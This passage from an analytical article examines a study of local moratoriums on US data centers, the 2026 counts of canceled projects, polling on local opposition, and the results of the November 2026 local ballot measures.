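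His evidence on local news is mixed too. In 60 percent of counties with at least three local news outlets, journalists had reported on a project by the month it was announced, compared with 40 percent of counties with fewer outlets. But over the next five months, counties with and without such reports adopted restrictions at almost the same rate (11 of 82 and 10 of 82). News coverage may help residents attend a hearing in time, but these figures give little reason to think it leads to more moratoriums.

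### Construction under early restrictions

To see whether restrictions affect construction, Miklian examined 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a local government in the same county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, a far smaller share of those projects than of the others had started construction.

| Projects | Total | Started | Canceled |
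|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction in the county | 110 | 18 (16%) | 24 (22%) |
| All others | 788 | 370 (47%) | 71 (9%) |

Most of the 31-percentage-point gap in construction is due to timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to break ground, and many would not have started by October even without a restriction. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to 7.9 points.

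The 95 percent interval for that estimate runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more, so the data are consistent with a substantial reduction in construction, no effect, or a slight increase. Only 15 of the 110 projects had a full year of follow-up, so more time would help.

Even a clear gap would not prove that the pauses caused it. Residents and officials may be more likely to fight projects that were already in trouble, such as those without financing or a grid connection. The study also matches projects to restrictions by county, so some of the 110 projects were never under a pause. A city's moratorium doesn't apply outside the city, and only 39 of the 175 matches involve a measure adopted by a county government. Even those measures may exempt the project.

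Only eight of the 24 project cancellations in counties with early restrictions clearly came after the restriction. Ten came before it, including those in Apex, North Carolina, and Lansing, Michigan, and six came in the same month. Counting all 24, projects in these counties were more than twice as likely to be canceled as projects elsewhere. Excluding the 16 projects that were not clearly canceled after a restriction, the cancellation rate is about 9 percent, the same as elsewhere. This comparison is rough because the newer projects had less time to fail and some of the recorded dates are late.

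None of this shows that moratoriums don't work, and the study could miss their most important effect. If a developer never proposes a project in a county because of its moratorium, no database will list that project as canceled. But the developer may build the same data center in another county, in which case the moratorium has moved construction without reducing the national total.

### Earlier protests and Birmingham's exemptions

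Construction had started on 17 of the 71 projects in counties with a recorded protest or other opposition before the first restriction, compared with only one of the 39 in counties without. After adjustment, the difference was 18.8 percentage points, with an interval of 6.7 to 31.1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Miklian had expected the opposite, that early restrictions would reduce construction most where residents had already organized.

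Miklian suggests that people are more likely to organize against a project once the developer has filed an application, bought land or received permits, when the project is further along and a moratorium on new applications may not cover it. This seems the most plausible explanation, so the pattern is not good evidence that protests help developers. The four sources Miklian used to identify opposition may also have missed small protests, in which case some of the 39 projects counted as unopposed did face opposition.

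He concludes that residents are more likely to succeed if their local government acts preemptively. The 39 projects are weak evidence for this, because developers had already announced them by the month of the restriction. They support the narrower claim that a council has more influence before a project has permits.

A moratorium can exempt projects already in permitting, as it did in Birmingham, Alabama. On March 3, 2026, the city council unanimously adopted a 180-day pause on data centers of 20 MW or more, which applied only to applications filed after that date. Two projects already in permitting, an expansion by the developer DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by the computing company Nebius, could continue under the old rules. The pause gave residents time to influence the rules for later data centers.

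A cutoff date like Birmingham's gives companies a reason to apply early if they know a vote is coming, as happened in Seattle. Independence, Missouri, instead exempted a specific project, by Nebius, that the city was already reviewing. Miklian's main comparison still counts that project among the 110 because it is in a county with an early restriction. Removing it changes the estimated gap only slightly, from 7.9 to 8.8 points, but the group may include other exempt projects.

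### Estimates of canceled and delayed projects

Other researchers count the projects that opposition has stopped, without comparing them to a control group. Heatmap counted two cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (cited in Smolaks, 2026, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*).

The totals for 2026 depend heavily on whether they include delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter were 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, another group that tracks the industry, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3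 doubled*, 2026). That implies about eight were stopped in the second quarter, so many of Data Center Watch's 45 were probably delays.

The dollar figures are even harder to compare. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that projects worth $64 billion stopped in the third quarter. Johnson gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) had counted nearly as much for 2026 alone by early October. These sums all depend on what developers said they would spend, and a single proposal can distort them. The original $100 billion plan for Stratos in Utah was larger than Relae's total for the third quarter.

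It is also uncertain how many of the projects would have gone ahead without opposition. According to Gizmodo, Heatmap found that about 40 percent of data centers facing sustained local opposition are eventually canceled. But many projects fail for other reasons. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, told Heatmap he expected only about 10 percent of the projects then under way to be completed. If he is even roughly right, some of the canceled projects that drew protests would have failed anyway.

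Future restrictions may be a bigger risk to the industry than those already in place. After the November elections, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

### What polls found

Opposition to nearby data centers is widespread and strong. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, about 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, the Washington Examiner reported. In an NBC News exit poll in November, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, according to Stanciuc. The two results do not necessarily show that opposition rose, because Gallup surveyed adults in general and NBC surveyed people who had voted.

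A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. People can oppose a data center near their home without wanting the government to stop them all, but the Ohio figure is close to the national opposition to a local data center. In Ohio at least, most opponents therefore seem willing to support a wider pause.

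The exit poll also found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters may call many issues important when a pollster lists them, and the question combined AI with data centers.

### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the restrictive side won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article from the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them.

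The approved measures include five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Grove City, Ohio, will require a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The defeat of some other measures will directly prevent construction. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings that would have allowed data centers on particular sites. Those rejections are a clearer obstacle than a moratorium because a developer can't wait for them to expire.

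Miklian found that the restrictive side won 42 of 42 measures. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a third count, by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, of 44 wins out of 45. The counts differ mainly in what they include as a data center measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes measures where "the question itself is about data centers", zoning votes on data center sites, and voter-approval rules written to stop a data center.

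Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, is the exception in the press counts. Voters there rejected, 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected the data center Applied Digital was already building there.

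Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said it would have covered other businesses too and cost too much for a small city. Supporters blamed the defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Hankey had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025, and the measure's main advocate said residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began, a complaint also heard in other places.

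Harwood's vote was therefore not a vote for data centers, despite several headlines. Miklian had good reason to leave it out of a count of questions specifically about data centers, but that distinction is hard to apply consistently. Ballotpedia's 40 wins include two votes in Adams County, Ohio, that introduced general zoning, and Grove City's measure covers any large development. The result is overwhelming whether the count is narrow or broad.

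In Miklian's 42 contests, the restrictive side won between 60 and 88 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent. About three quarters of the places he could match to 2024 presidential results had voted for Donald Trump. The restrictive side won 80 percent in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 65 percent.

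These places are not a random sample of the country, because towns where nobody objects to data centers rarely vote on them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures and that residents put more than half of the measures on the ballot themselves. Still, the median result is very close to the 76 percent opposition in the national exit poll, so the ballot towns may not be as unusual as these facts suggest.

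More restrictions followed within days. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, although it had received no applications to build one (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 30, 2027.

By mid-November, voters had decided 47 local measures in 2026 and taken the restrictive side in 46 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more are scheduled for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, will vote on two on December 1, concerning up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, but neither will decide whether the developer can build it. Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on whether to ban data centers of 25 MW or more, in response to a project planned by the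 developer Stark Power. The Mandan vote will be a better test than Harwood of whether North Dakotans see data centers differently from voters elsewhere.
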